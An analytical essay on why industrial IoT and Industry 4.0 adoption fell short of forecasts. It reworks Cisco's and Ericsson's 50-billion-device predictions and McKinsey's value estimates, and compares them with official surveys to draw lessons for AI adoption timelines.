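# Why industrial IoT and Industry 4.0 adoption lagged forecasts, and what that implies for AI deployment timelines

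## What industrial digitization was meant to do, and how a forecast of it can be scored

Industrial digitization means connecting the machines in factories, power plants, mines and transport to computers that can collect their data and act on it. Two names for it became common in the 2010s. Industrial IoT (Internet of Things) covers the sensors, the machines and the networks that connect them to computers. Industry 4.0, named in a German initiative of 2011, covers a wider programme of linking machines, products, planning software and suppliers through data. During that decade, network suppliers, consultancies, manufacturers and governments forecast that factories would soon be full of connected machines worth trillions of dollars a year. Adoption came later and yielded less than most of them expected. People who now forecast how fast companies will adopt AI face a similar problem, and the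 industrial forecasts are old enough to check.

### How a reading travels through a factory

Engineers usually describe a factory's computer systems as layers. The common scheme is ISA-95, a standard from the International Society of Automation that numbers the layers from 0 (the physical process) to 4 (business planning). Suppose an electric motor driving a pump begins to run hot because a bearing is wearing out.

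A sensor on the motor's casing, at level 1, sends the temperature to a programmable logic controller at level 2, a rugged industrial computer that switches a machine's motors and valves according to its sensors. If the temperature exceeds a limit that an engineer has set, the controller commands an actuator, here a breaker, to cut the power. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes this circuit of sensor, controller and actuator as a control loop, with a cycle time of anything from milliseconds to minutes. The loop protects the motor even if the reading never leaves the machine. Factories have had such loops for decades. The first programmable logic controller appeared in 1969, according to *Recommendations for implementing the strategic initiative INDUSTRIE 4.0* (Kagermann, Wahlster and Helbig, 2013).

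A supervisory system, often a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, collects readings from many controllers. It shows them on an operator's screen, raises alarms, and passes the values to a data historian, a database of readings over time. An operator who looks back over a month of readings can see a slow rise in the motor's temperature that never reached the controller's limit.

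Production-management software handles schedules, work orders, quality checks and maintenance, on a scale of shifts, hours and minutes. In response to the rising temperature, it can book a repair for Thursday night and move Friday's batch to another line. ISA-95 puts this software and SCADA at level 3. The company's enterprise resource planning (ERP) system is at level 4 and works in days, weeks and months. It can order the new bearing, record the cost and change the delivery date on a customer's order.

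Even the phrase "real time" means something different at each level. According to the OPC Foundation's *ISA-95*, a summary by an industry body for data-exchange standards, a controller responds in fractions of a second, and level 3 software expects information within a few seconds. For a planning system, "real time" can mean once a day or a few hours after the shift ends.

Many firms lack some of the layers. Official figures reported in The Brussels Times' *Large firms dominate EU e-business adoption, leaving small ones far behind* show that 41 percent of small enterprises in the EU used a planning system of this kind in 2025, compared with 89 percent of large ones. If a layer is missing or two layers don't connect, someone has to retype the reading or it goes no further.

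### Why factory and office computing grew apart

The controllers and supervisory systems are operational technology, the hardware and software that run physical equipment, while the planning system is office information technology. According to NIST, early operational technology had little in common with office computing because it was isolated from other networks and ran proprietary protocols on specialised hardware.

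There were good reasons for this. When an office computer crashes, it can be restarted, usually with only a delay. A controller that restarts in the middle of a chemical process may ruin the product or injure someone. Control engineers therefore put human safety first and protecting the process second, while office IT staff mainly worry about keeping data confidential and correct.

An IT department can often send out software updates automatically, but in a plant, both the vendor and the owner need to test an update thoroughly, and the owner has to schedule the outage days or weeks ahead. Sometimes only one vendor can service the system, and it may withdraw support if the owner installs another company's software without approval. Older controllers may have no spare memory or computing power for new functions.

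NIST puts the typical life of office IT components at three to five years and that of operational technology at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer. A company that replaces equipment only at the end of its life would therefore renew between a fifth and a third of its office equipment each year, but only about 7 to 10 percent of its plant controls. A controller installed in 2012 would not be due for replacement until sometime between 2022 and 2027. These lifetimes are rules of thumb from a security handbook, so the arithmetic is rough. Still, it implies that for any forecast made in the early 2010s with a target date of 2020, much of the growth would have to come from legacy equipment, meaning machines and controllers still in productive use that their makers never built to share data. Owners would have to retrofit them by adding sensors, connections or software.

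### What connection promised to add

As cheap standard network equipment gradually replaced the older proprietary kind, it became practical to send readings out of the plant. With industrial IoT, the motor's temperature also goes to a gateway near the machine, which forwards it to a data platform on the site, in a company data centre or in the cloud. Software there can compare the motor with others of the same type elsewhere. If the comparison suggests that the bearing will soon fail, the company can replace it before it does. This is predictive maintenance, as opposed to repair on a fixed schedule or after a breakdown. *The industrial internet of things (IIoT)* (Boyes, Hallaq and colleagues, 2018) defines industrial IoT partly by its purpose, which is to raise the overall value of production, for instance through higher productivity, lower labour and energy costs, or a shorter time from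 order to finished product.

Industry 4.0 promised more than this. Kagermann and colleagues wrote for a working group whose members included Bosch, Siemens, SAP and ABB, all of which sell industrial equipment or software, and they wanted Germany to become the leading supplier of the new technology. They asked for "vertical" integration, which passes data between the machines and the planning system, and "horizontal" integration, which passes data between a manufacturer and its suppliers and customers. They also wanted engineering data to follow a product along the whole chain. With all this in place, a factory could make a single custom item at a profit, accept last-minute changes and work around a supplier's failure, because managers could see the state of production as it happened.

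According to Kagermann and colleagues, information and communication technology already supported roughly 90 percent of industrial manufacturing processes, but connections between systems tended to stop at the boundary of the factory or company. Their plan therefore depended on interoperability, the ability of systems from different makers to exchange data and interpret it in the same way, and they thought only a common set of standards could provide it.

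Boyes and colleagues find "considerable overlap" between Industry 4.0 and the "Industrial Internet", the American name for much the same idea, and Kagermann and colleagues list the American term as another name for their own. The difference that matters for checking forecasts is that industrial IoT consists of equipment, which one can at least try to count, while Industry 4.0 also includes changes in how companies organise work and deal with each other. A manufacturer could install thousands of sensors and achieve very little of Industry 4.0. Writers also disagree about which equipment counts as industrial IoT. Some include SCADA and others treat it as a predecessor, so a water utility with a supervisory system from the 1990s might count as an early adopter or as a firm that has yet to start.

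### Four quantities that forecasts blur

A forecast about this technology may concern the number of connected devices, the number of firms that use it at all, the number that use it at scale, or the resulting economic value. People often wrote as if all of these would rise together, but they may not.

In a hypothetical industry of 100 firms, 60 have run a pilot, a limited trial on one line or site. Of those 60, 15 have reached at-scale adoption, or routine use across a company's relevant sites, and 5 of the 15 can show a measurable profit from it. A consultant who predicted that most firms would be using the technology by now can claim success by counting pilots. One who predicted that half would use it at scale was wrong by a wide margin. An investor who assumed that all 60 users were profiting from it overestimated twelvefold. A sensor supplier may still have met its sales forecast exactly,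 since 15 large manufacturers can buy more sensors than 85 small ones.

The same is true of real figures. Device counts, including the forecast of 50 billion by 2020, are based on estimates of how many devices are in use. IEEE Spectrum's *The Internet of Fewer Things* (2016) explains that analysts take annual sales from manufacturers and distributors, subtract a percentage for devices that owners replace or throw away, and add what remains from earlier years. For 2016, the research firm Gartner estimated 6.4 billion devices, excluding smartphones, tablets and computers, while its competitor IHS Markit estimated 17.6 billion, including them. Some of the devices counted never go online. An IHS Markit director guessed that perhaps half of the internet-capable gadgets in cars ever get connected.

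The best European source on whether firms use IoT at all is *Use of Internet of Things in enterprises* (2022), from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. In 2021, 29 percent of EU enterprises with at least ten people used IoT devices. That figure includes any use, so a factory whose only IoT device was a door camera counted as an adopter. Of the enterprises that used IoT, 72 percent used it to secure their premises, with cameras and similar devices. Only 24 percent, or about 7 percent of all enterprises of that size, used sensors to monitor the condition of equipment and maintain it accordingly. Among manufacturers that used IoT, 32 percent used it in production.

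At-scale adoption is closer to what most forecasters had in mind, and *The Internet of Things* (Chui, Collins and Patel, 2021), a review from the consultancy McKinsey, counts only that and excludes pilots. Its estimates of economic value are harder to check. They include consumer surplus, the benefit that buyers receive beyond what they pay, so they measure neither contributions to GDP nor sales of IoT products. If connected machines made a product cheaper to produce and competition forced the manufacturer to pass the whole saving on to customers, McKinsey's measure would rise while the manufacturer's profit stayed the same. Company accounts alone therefore could not refute such a forecast.

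An adoption rate also depends on what it is a percentage of. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compares three surveys from the end of 2025. About 18 percent of US firms had adopted AI, about 41 percent of the workforce used generative AI at work, and about 78 percent of the labour force worked for a firm that had adopted AI. The surveys also differ in wording, but Allen thinks the gap probably comes mostly from whom each one samples and what it counts. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 percent of US firms but employ 56 percent of the workers, and large firms adopt AI at higher rates. A forecast that "half of the economy will use AI by 2025" could therefore be scored as right or wrong, depending on the survey used.

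### Whose numbers to trust

Suppliers know best what they have shipped, but they often do not know whether customers have switched the devices on. They also gain if other customers believe that everyone is buying. Janna Anderson of Elon University, who helped survey more than 1,600 experts on the subject in 2013, told IEEE Spectrum that people who market the technology, or whose income depends on enthusiasm for it, were more likely to make enthusiastic predictions.

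Expert estimates can cover quantities that sales records miss. Chui and colleagues based their figures for at-scale adoption and for the effect of each application on what they call the "collective assessment of experts" in each field. This is reasonable when nobody has measured these quantities, but an outsider cannot repeat the assessment. McKinsey also sells advice on IoT, to more than 350 large clients by its own count, and its experts presumably know those clients better than they know other companies.

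Government statisticians have no product to sell and draw their samples from the whole economy. Eurostat's figures come from a survey of 148,000 enterprises. *Advanced Technologies Adoption and Use by U.S. Firms* introduces data on advanced technology from the US Census Bureau's 2018 Annual Business Survey, which sampled more than 850,000 firms. Where the law requires firms to respond, those with no adoption to report respond too, which removes a bias found in most industry polls.

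The AI adoption rate that an official survey measures still depends on how the question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau's fortnightly business survey asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began to ask about "any of its business functions", and St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that the measured rate rose from about 10 percent to 17 percent. In manufacturing, by Allen's figures, the new wording more than doubled the rate, raising it by 7.5 percentage points. The earlier rates, which economists had taken as a sign that AI was spreading slowly among firms, were low largely because of the question's wording.

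To score a forecast fairly, one has to compare it with an official measurement of the same quantity, for the population and date the forecaster chose. For devices, at-scale adoption and value, there is often no official measurement, and the only figures come from suppliers and consultants. Because they have a commercial interest in adoption, they are likely to overstate it. If a company that sold connected machines admitted that its customers were stuck, that admission therefore deserves more weight than its success stories.

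## The forecast of 50 billion connected devices by 2020

The forecast of 50 billion connected devices by 2020 came from Ericsson, the Swedish maker of mobile network equipment. Miguel Blockstrand of Ericsson told IoT Global Network (2013) that the company arrived at the number during a strategy review in 2009. Converge Digest's *Ericsson's Vestberg* (2010) reports that Hans Vestberg, the company's new chief executive, announced it at a press conference in Barcelona in February 2010. He repeated it to shareholders in April.

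It is hard to tell how firmly Vestberg meant the forecast. Converge Digest reported it as a prediction, but in an interview for Fortune's *Ericsson CEO devices not phones are the future of wireless* (2010) he called it "our vision", and a company's vision partly reflects what it wants to sell. A year later, Ericsson said the world might even pass 50 billion.

Ericsson's white paper *More than 50 billion connected devices* (2011) has a section on the "numbers behind the number", which gives figures as examples of broad trends. By 2020, the company expected 3 billion people to have enough money to buy information around the clock, and it thought such customers in mature markets would typically own 5 to 10 devices each. It also expected 1.5 billion vehicles and 3 billion utility meters. Even if all 3 billion people owned that many devices and every vehicle and meter went online, the total would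 be between 19.5 and 34.5 billion, well short of the 50 billion forecast. The list ends with 100 billion processors shipped, each able to communicate, but many such processors never join a network.

### Reworking Cisco's calculation

In April 2011 Dave Evans, chief futurist at the network-equipment maker Cisco, published the same figure in *The Internet of Things: How the Next Evolution of the Internet Is Changing Everything* (2011). Unlike Vestberg, he described a method. He took a count of 500 million connected devices in 2003 from the research firm Forrester, and a growth rate from researchers in China who had found that the internet doubled in size every 5.32 years. The number of devices in year *t* would then be:

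500 million × 2^((*t* − 2003) / 5.32)

This gives 1.2 billion devices for 2010 and 4.6 billion for 2020, after 17 years or about 3.2 doublings. The 2020 figure is less than a tenth of the forecast.

But Evans put the number for 2010 at 12.5 billion, citing Cisco's own estimate and the rapid growth of smartphones and tablets. Restarting the doubling from there gives 24 billion for 2015 and 46 billion for 2020, close to the 25 and 50 billion he published. The forecast therefore depends on the 12.5 billion figure, and Evans did not show how Cisco had arrived at it. It is almost exactly ten times what his rule gives for 2010, which raises the possibility of a misplaced decimal point. However, other estimates from the time are much closer to 12.5 billion than to 1.2 billion, so the factor of ten may be a coincidence.

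The evidence for the growth rate was also weak. The researchers had studied routing data from 2001 to 2006, which show how networks connect to each other, not how many devices are on them. By February 2012, Evans had changed the rate to a doubling every 3.5 years, according to ITWeb's *10 in 10* (2012). From 12.5 billion in 2010, that would give about 90 billion in 2020. Yet he expected a little over seven devices per person within ten years, which is still not far above 50 billion.

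Cisco's other forecasts varied widely. Evans predicted in *Top 25 Technology Predictions* (December 2009) that there would be 35 billion devices by 2010, nearly three times his later estimate for that year. In March 2010, the company's chief technology officer, Padma Warrior, predicted a trillion by 2013, according to Design World's *Cisco: 1 Trillion Connected Devices by 2013* (2010).

In the 2011 paper, Evans named three main barriers: the move to IPv6, a newer system of internet addresses with room for far more devices; power for the sensors, since nobody can change batteries in billions of them; and agreement on standards. He thought it was "only a matter of time" before the industry solved all three. He did not list retrofitting machines, or the changes in jobs and procedures that a company might need before it could use the data. His formula also has no term for how long equipment lasts,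 although a plant may keep a controller for 15 years.

### Scoring the forecasts

Evans included phones and tablets, so his forecast should be compared with a count that also includes them. The market research firm IoT Analytics estimated 21.7 billion active connected devices for 2020, according to CRN India's *At 12 billion, IoT connections to surpass non-IoT devices in 2020* (2020). Of these, 11.7 billion were IoT devices, such as connected cars, smart-home devices and industrial equipment, and the rest were phones, laptops and other computers. No statistical office publishes a worldwide count to check this estimate against. If it is roughly right, the forecast of 50 billion was about 2.3 times the actual number.

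Much better forecasts were available in the same year. IoT Now (2011) reported that Machina Research, a British analyst firm, expected 12 billion machine connections in 2020, excluding phones, computers and tablets. With Machina's help, GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, published a forecast of just over 24 billion connected devices of all kinds in *Proliferation of Connected Devices will create a $1.2tr Revenue Opportunity for Operators*.

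The table compares these forecasts with IoT Analytics' estimates for 2020. IEEE Spectrum collected the 2016 figures after several forecasters had lowered their expectations.

| Forecaster | Year | Phones and computers | Forecast for 2020 (billion) | Estimate for 2020 (billion) | Forecast ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans, Cisco | 2011 | included | 50 | 21.7 | 2.3 |
| GSMA and Machina | 2011 | included | 24 | 21.7 | 1.1 |
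| Machina | 2011 | excluded | 12 | 11.7 | 1.0 |
| Evans, revised | 2016 | included | 30 | 21.7 | 1.4 |
| Gartner | 2016 | excluded | 20.8 | 11.7 | 1.8 |
| International Data Corp. | 2016 | excluded | 28.1 | 11.7 | 2.4 |

The revised forecasts made four years before 2020 were still less accurate than Machina's, made nine years before. Ericsson had lowered its forecast to 28 billion devices and moved the date to 2021. The least accurate forecasts were those of a trillion devices, made by Warrior for 2013 and IBM for 2015. Even IHS Markit's broad count for 2016 was only 17.6 billion, so both were too high by a factor of more than 50.

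Much of Cisco's error was already in its device count for 2011. GSMA put the number of connected devices that year at about 9 billion. Applying Evans's growth rate to that figure gives 29 billion for 2020 instead of 46 billion. His method overshot by 24 billion, of which about 17 billion came from the starting count and about 7 billion from growth that was slower than he assumed. This split is approximate because GSMA's starting figure is also an estimate. But it suggests that the shortfall from 50 billion overstates how slowly buyers adopted connected devices, since it was largely due to a counting error.

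### What counts as a device

More recent estimates appear to agree. IoT Analytics (2026) counted 21.1 billion IoT devices at the end of 2025, Transforma Insights' *Global IoT connections will grow* (2026) gives 21 billion, and Ericsson's *IoT connections outlook* gives 22.3 billion. According to IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025), IoT Analytics expects 39 billion in 2030 and more than 50 billion only by 2035.

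These counts leave out phones and computers, which Evans included, so the 15-year delay they imply is too long. There were about 10 billion phones and computers in 2020. If that number stays the same, the total by his definition was about 31 billion in 2025 and will be about 49 billion in 2030, which would make the original forecast about ten years late.

Saunders (2026), in *Operators must adapt their strategies to capture growing high-bandwidth IoT connectivity revenue*, gives a far lower total. Her consultancy, Analysys Mason, counts just over 4 billion connections in 2025 and expects over 8 billion by 2034. These figures cover only the wireless connections that network operators sell, which excludes a television on its owner's Wi-Fi. IoT Analytics says that cellular networks carry 22 percent of the 21.1 billion connections it counts, which is about 4.6 billion. The two firms' totals differ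 fivefold, but their figures are close for the connections that both count.

Counts differ even under a narrow definition. Transforma Insights counts 2.4 billion cellular IoT devices at the end of 2025, while the research firm Berg Insight counts 4.2 billion, as reported in Advanced Television's *Cellular IoT connectivity revenues at €14.5bn in 2025* (2026). Nearly all of the difference is in China, where Transforma counts about 1.3 billion devices (54 percent of its total) and Berg counts 2.95 billion for the three big Chinese operators. Outside China, their counts are about 1.1 billion and 1.25 billion. The two firms seem to disagree mainly about how far to trust the Chinese operators' figures.

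None of these totals is a good measure of factory adoption, because the world could reach 50 billion devices with most factory machines still unconnected. Almost 60 percent of the devices in Transforma's count belong to consumers. By 2035, Transforma expects the two largest groups to be inventory management, mostly electronic shelf labels in shops, and audio-visual equipment such as televisions and smart speakers.

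### Why the high number spread

By the end of 2011, there were forecasts of both 24 billion and 50 billion connected devices for 2020, covering much the same set of devices, and most journalists used the higher one. Pew Research Center (2012) cited Cisco's numbers as background in a report. In Pew Research Center's *The Internet of Things Will Thrive by 2025* (2014), the author Patrick Tucker listed 50 billion by 2020 among "the easy facts". He also cited Cisco for a count of 13 billion in 2013, only slightly more than Evans's figure for 2010.

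Hatton (2020), in *The Internet of Things Myth part 1*, thinks the 50 billion figure made headlines because it was one of the larger ones. He has an interest in the matter, because he founded Machina, which made a good forecast of its own, but Evans similarly told IEEE Spectrum that people latch onto numbers that are hard to fathom. Size can't be the whole reason, because the forecasts of a trillion were 20 times larger and never became the standard figure. They were for 2013 and 2015, so they failed quickly, while nobody could check a forecast for 2020 for most of a decade. Two large companies also gave the same 50 billion figure, which probably helped by making it look as if one had confirmed the other.

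Ericsson and IBM both stood to gain from the growth in connected devices that they described. Ericsson's *Transformation of people, business and society through broadband* (2010) reports a speech in which Vestberg urged mobile operators, who are Ericsson's customers, to seize the growth that 50 billion devices would bring. When Ericsson later launched a service for connecting machines, it said the launch "paves the way for 50 billion connected devices in 2020". IBM's chief executive, Sam Palmisano, spoke of "a trillion connected and intelligent things", and IT Jungle's *As I See It* noted that IBM sold the computers needed to handle them.

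This fits Janna Anderson's remark that people with a stake in the technology make more enthusiastic predictions. For the survey behind her remark, Pew Research Center invited widely quoted technology builders and analysts, along with some people who had made insightful predictions before. Of the 1,606 who responded, 83 percent expected the Internet of Things to have widespread and beneficial effects on everyday life by 2025. Because the respondents selected themselves, that percentage can't be generalized to all experts. It does suggest that a reporter who called a widely quoted expert would probably have reached an optimist.

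Commercial interest doesn't always produce a high forecast. GSMA's members had as much to gain as Ericsson, and GSMA was nearly right. Ericsson (2015) forecast 1.5 billion cellular machines and consumer devices for 2021, which was too low. IoT Analytics expected cellular IoT to pass 2 billion by the end of 2020, according to IoT Business News' *Global IoT device connections to reach 11.7 billion in 2020*. Ericsson's 2019 forecasts of mobile traffic and subscriptions for 2025 were all within 16 percent of the outcome, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ericsson's Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss*. Ericsson could base those six-year forecasts on measurements of working networks. The 50 billion forecast included many products not yet on sale, so there was little evidence to restrain optimism.

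Forecasters can also be selective about their record. In 2025 IoT Analytics pointed out that the year's total was only 400 million below its 2018 forecast. But in 2020 it had forecast more than 30 billion IoT connections for 2025, over 40 percent too many.

### Right direction, wrong date

Some in the industry think the exact numbers matter less than the trend. Vernon Turner, an analyst at International Data Corp., told IEEE Spectrum in 2016 that it was more practical to treat the estimates as a signal. Bob Heile, who worked on standards for wireless networks, called the trend "absolutely undeniable". He was right about the trend, since the number of IoT devices rose by about 80 percent between 2020 and 2025, and the world may well reach Evans's total around 2030.

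But every published forecast, including Machina's, got the direction right, because nobody expected the number of devices to fall. A good forecast also had to be accurate about how many devices there would be at a given date, and a ten-year error is serious for investors. Suppose a supplier spent $100 million in 2010 on a product line that it expected to be worth $300 million in 2020, a return of 11.6 percent a year. If the product line takes until 2030 to reach that value, the return falls to 5.6 percent a year, which may not cover the cost of capital.

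Revenue also disappointed mobile operators. In a survey Ericsson published in 2010, consumers considered $29 to $46 a month acceptable for connecting a combination of extra devices. In 2025, operators earned an average of €0.31 a month from each IoT connection, according to Berg Insight. Connections grew by 11 percent that year, and revenue from them grew by 5 percent.

Setting a later date for the forecast would not remove some causes of the delay. Hatton points out that people replace a phone every two or three years but keep lighting and music systems far longer, and that many connected products weren't useful enough to justify their higher price. Connections required by law were also late. In 2020 the EU was 200 million smart meters short of its original targets, and delays to the rule requiring automatic emergency calls from cars left up to another 100 million devices unconnected. Together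 these make up only about 1 percent of the gap between 50 billion and the actual total, but they show that installation can take years longer than planned even when the law requires it.

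## McKinsey's forecast of the value of connected machines, and its own review

Ericsson and Cisco forecast the number of connected devices, while the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, tried to forecast their economic value. Its 2015 report, *The Internet of Things: Mapping the Value Beyond the Hype*, estimated $3.9 trillion to $11.1 trillion a year by 2025. In their 2021 review, Chui and colleagues lowered the range to between $2.8 trillion and $6.3 trillion and tried to explain the difference.

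It is fair to treat McKinsey's figures for "potential" value as forecasts. Although "potential" could mean a ceiling that nobody expected to reach, each figure includes an estimate of how many users would have adopted the technology by the target year. Chui and colleagues also treat the figures as forecasts when they compare them with the value "captured" by 2020.

### How the model works

McKinsey sorted the uses of connected devices into nine settings, including factories, homes and vehicles. For each use, it multiplied three quantities:

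value = adoption × impact × scale

Adoption is the share of potential users who use the technology at scale. Impact is the change the technology makes to a user's costs or revenue. Scale is the size of the activity affected, which depends on things IoT suppliers don't control, such as the oil price or the cost of a hospital bed.

Suppose a country's factories are all the same size and together cost $100 billion a year to run. A forecaster expects half of them to manage production with connected sensors and cut their costs by 12 percent. The forecast value is $100 billion × 0.5 × 0.12, or $6 billion a year. In the forecast year, only a quarter of the factories use the sensors, and those factories cut their costs by 10 percent. The actual value is $2.5 billion, which is $3.5 billion less than forecast.

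Adoption's share of that error is harder to determine because it depends on which correction the forecaster makes first. If the forecaster corrects adoption first, the value drops from $6 billion to $3 billion, and correcting the saving then lowers it to $2.5 billion, so adoption explains 86 percent of the error. If the forecaster corrects the saving first, the value drops to $5 billion and then to $2.5 billion, so adoption explains 71 percent. Either order is valid, so any such percentage, including McKinsey's, is approximate.

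Multiplying adoption by impact also widens the range. If the highest plausible adoption rate is 1.7 times the lowest, and the same is true of impact, the highest value is 2.9 times the lowest, which is about the ratio of McKinsey's $11.1 trillion to its $3.9 trillion. In a blog post on both reports, Wladawsky-Berger (2022) attributes the wide range to the many unknowns in 2015, including the cost of the technology, the speed of deployment, government policy and whether workers and consumers would accept it.

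The totals may also count some savings more than once. Chui and colleagues warn that their estimates are "not additive" because some uses overlap, yet the published totals are the sums of the estimates for the nine settings, apart from rounding. Any overlap between settings would make the totals too high, although McKinsey left out some uses, which would make them too low.

### What the review changed

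The table gives McKinsey's forecasts from 2015 and its estimates from 2021, in billions of dollars a year.

| Setting | 2020, forecast in 2015 | 2020, estimate in 2021 | 2025, forecast in 2015 | 2025, forecast in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | 350–1,075 | 140–360 | 1,200–3,700 | 690–1,750 |
| Human health | 60–540 | 120–280 | 170–1,590 | 350–780 |
| Work sites (mines, oil fields, construction) | 100–180 | 40–130 | 160–920 | 220–790 |
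| Cities | 120–730 | 160–290 | 930–1,700 | 470–840 |
| Shops, banks and arenas | 90–250 | 50–110 | 420–1,200 | 310–610 |
| Outdoors between cities | 160–240 | 50–100 | 550–850 | 200–430 |
| Homes | 60–100 | 90–160 | 200–350 | 280–520 |
| Vehicles | 130–460 | 70–120 | 210–740 | 210–340 |
| Offices | 20–50 | 10–40 | 60–140 | 90–230 |
| All settings | 1,100–3,600 | 740–1,600 | 3,900–11,100 | 2,800–6,300 |

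The top of McKinsey's range for 2025 fell by $4.8 trillion, and factories account for about 40 percent of that drop. McKinsey's factory category also includes farms and hospitals, as places with standardized processes. In 2020, farms and hospitals produced about a third of the category's value, mostly through better crop yields.

Chui and colleagues attribute 75 percent of the fall from the 2025 maximum to slower adoption and 25 percent to lower impact. The split excludes changes in scale, which they found to be small. Hospitals were slower than expected to start using connected devices to manage their operations, as were shops to start sending customers personalized offers. Devices to prevent road deaths and to monitor illness were among the uses that had less impact than forecast.

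In the review, McKinsey forecasts a value of $5.5 trillion to $12.6 trillion in 2030. If value grows at a steady rate from 2025 to that range, it will reach the bottom of the original range about two and a half years late and the top about four years late. For factories, where the 2030 range is $1.4 trillion to $3.3 trillion, the delays are about four and six years.

### Why homes beat the forecast and factories did not

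Homes were the only setting for which McKinsey raised its estimates for both 2020 and 2025. The next table breaks down the change in the 2025 estimates, in percentage points of the original forecast.

| Source of the change | Factories, low estimate | Factories, high estimate | Homes, low estimate | Homes, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | −35 | −37 | +81 | +72 |
| Impact | −5 | −14 | −32 | −10 |
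| Scale | −3 | −2 | −9 | −12 |
| Total | −43 | −53 | +40 | +50 |

For factories, slower adoption cut the high estimate by about $1.4 trillion, lower impact by $0.5 trillion, and scale by less than $0.1 trillion. Chui and colleagues blame the slow adoption on long-lived equipment, a late move to cloud computing, and the failure of more than 70 percent of manufacturers to get past pilots. Impact fell short partly because factories have machines of many makes and ages, whose data is difficult to combine.

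The technology also did less than expected in homes. Owners still had to carry robot vacuum cleaners from room to room, and video monitoring systems raised too many false alarms. Adoption of devices that automate chores still rose from 3 to 10 percent in developed countries, helped by cheap imitations of the premium brands. Smart speakers, which were also fairly cheap and easy to learn, let households control their other devices.

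A household can buy a robot vacuum cleaner without asking anyone else and use it the same day. McKinsey estimates that 80 to 90 percent of business deployments take place at existing sites, where someone has to connect new devices to old systems without stopping work for too long. According to Chui and colleagues, the home devices that save the most energy or water often need professional installation too, and many people put that off until they renovate. The contrast between homes and businesses is therefore partly between devices that work on their own and devices that someone has to fit into an existing system.

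The success in homes was also small and hard to verify. At the top of the ranges, the value in homes exceeded the 2020 forecast by $60 billion, while the value in factories fell short by $715 billion. Between 70 and 75 percent of the home value is non-monetary, mainly time saved on chores. McKinsey converts that time into dollars at a rate that depends on wages, whereas a factory owner who buys sensors will want to see the savings in the accounts.

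### The headline figure for 2020

Chui and colleagues write that the technology generated $1.6 trillion in 2020, which they place "in the lower end" of the $1.1 trillion to $3.6 trillion forecast in 2015. But $1.6 trillion is the top of their own 2020 range, which starts at $740 billion. They say in a note that their percentages use maximum estimates unless stated otherwise, and the headline figure seems to do the same. The middle of the range is about $1.2 trillion, only just inside the 2015 forecast, and the bottom is well below it.

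Elsewhere, the review gives the 2020 value as $1.3 trillion. McKinsey's summary of the review, *IoT value set to accelerate through 2030* (2021), has $1.6 trillion in nearly the same sentence, so the lower number may be left over from an earlier draft.

The same convention makes the result for factories look better. The review's figure for their value in 2020 is $360 billion, just inside the forecast of $350 billion to $1.1 trillion, but that is the top of an estimate that starts at $140 billion. All but the top $10 billion of the estimate is below the forecast range, so by McKinsey's own numbers factories probably missed even the lowest forecast for 2020. The result for homes is more reliable, because the middle of their estimated range, $125 billion, is still above the highest forecast of $100 billion.

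### Checking the adoption rates

Chui and colleagues could not compare the forecast with actual adoption because they had only expert judgments of it, for 2020 as well as for later years. The 75 percent that they attribute to slow adoption is therefore the difference between what McKinsey's experts believed in 2015 and what its experts believed about five years later. The later experts had more information, since they were judging the present.

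McKinsey estimated that 24 percent of potential users in manufacturing worldwide managed their operations with IoT at scale, with higher rates in developed countries and China. Official surveys give lower figures. According to CSO, Ireland's statistical office, 37 percent of Irish manufacturers used some kind of connected device in 2021, but only 10 percent used one in production, while 26 percent used them to secure their premises. Six percent used them to maintain machines or vehicles according to their condition, compared with McKinsey's worldwide estimate of about 10 percent for predictive maintenance in manufacturing.

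The Irish figures should be higher than McKinsey's because they include even limited use. The EU as a whole looks similar to Ireland. If manufacturers adopted IoT at the same rate as other firms, Eurostat's figures for 2021 imply that about 9 percent of them used it in production.

Finland comes closer to McKinsey's estimate. In 2020, 20 percent of Finnish manufacturers used IoT in the production process, according to Statistics Finland figures reported by The Nomad Today. This may include some firms that only tracked goods. The survey categories listed in AllThatStats' *Internet of Things by NACE Rev.2 activity* show that until 2020 Eurostat asked about production, logistics and product tracking in a single question.

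The OECD's *Measuring the Internet of Things* reports that the share of European firms using IoT rose by almost 8 percentage points in the year to 2021. Adoption may have sped up, but Eurostat rewrote its survey questions that year, so part of the rise may be due to the new wording. Outside Europe, the OECD reports that 23 percent of firms in Canada and 14 percent in South Korea used IoT in 2020, counting any use in any industry. The OECD also notes that countries have no agreed official definition of IoT, so small differences between their rates mean little.

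These surveys suggest that McKinsey's experts overestimated the share of manufacturers using the technology, at least in Europe. But the surveys count large and small firms equally, so they do not show that the dollar figures are too high. In the OECD's figures for 2020, the gap in adoption between large and small firms was as much as 20 percentage points. If the 10 percent of Irish manufacturers that used IoT in production were mostly large, they could easily account for a quarter of the industry's costs. The surveys also leave out China, which McKinsey expects to account for nearly half of the value from managing factory operations by 2030.

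### Was technology no longer the constraint?

Chui and colleagues conclude that by 2020 the technology was good enough and customers saw "real value" in it. They think the main obstacles for companies were change management, interoperability, installation, cybersecurity and privacy. If they are right, better technology would have done little to speed up adoption, which matters for anyone who expects AI to spread faster as it improves.

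They base this on interviews and a survey of more than 400 industry experts and business leaders. The components had improved, with sensors costing less than a third of their 2004 price and a 4G signal available to over 80 percent of the world's population. They also point to factories that had profited from the technology. Schneider Electric's 50-year-old plant at Le Vaudreuil in France cut its energy costs by 10 percent with IoT sensors and cut diagnosis and repair time by 20 percent by giving workers augmented reality, which overlays information on what they see.

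But at least two of the five obstacles, interoperability and installation, are largely technical. Chui and colleagues write that almost every at-scale deployment needs customization because systems from different makers don't work together. The technology for connecting the parts was not ready, even though the parts themselves were. They estimate that interoperability is needed for $1.4 trillion of the $5.5 trillion in value in their low scenario for 2030 (25 percent), and for $9.3 trillion of the $12.6 trillion in their high scenario (74 percent). The remaining value is smaller in the high scenario than in the low one, at $3.3 trillion compared with $4.1 trillion, so the entire increase between the two scenarios depends on interoperability.

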